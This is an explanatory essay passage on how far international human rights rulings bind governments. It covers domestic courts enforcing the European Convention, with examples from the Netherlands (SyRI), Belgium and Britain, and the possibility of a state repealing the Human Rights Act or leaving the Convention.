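Critics of international human rights law say it restrains only governments willing to be restrained. Russia ignored rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, several EU states were slow to obey the Court of Justice of the EU, and the United States has not accepted the jurisdiction of any international human rights court. Britain complied with the *Big Brother Watch* judgment, but it had already made the largest change for its own reasons.

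A state's courts can overrule its government, so the objection is wrong to treat the state as a single actor. The Dutch government wanted to keep SyRI, but Dutch judges stopped it under the European Convention. They relied on the Convention more than judges elsewhere might, because the Dutch constitution bars courts from reviewing whether acts of parliament are constitutional but requires them to set aside laws that conflict with binding treaties. Belgium's Constitutional Court likewise annulled parts of a law that the government had defended.

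Domestic judges can also apply an international test leniently. In Thompson and Carlo's case, the High Court in London applied Strasbourg's foreseeability test and ruled for the police. The test is still a check, since the Met had rewritten its policy with it in mind, but it gives judges a lot of discretion. Belgium's judges similarly accepted the government's view of the terrorist threat.

International rulings therefore work best where national judges can enforce them without the government's help. Their power to do so depends on domestic law, which a determined majority can change. British judges apply the European Convention on Human Rights because of the Human Rights Act, which Parliament could repeal. A state can also leave the Convention with six months' notice, and Britain's Conservative Party promised in October 2025 to leave if it returns to power.
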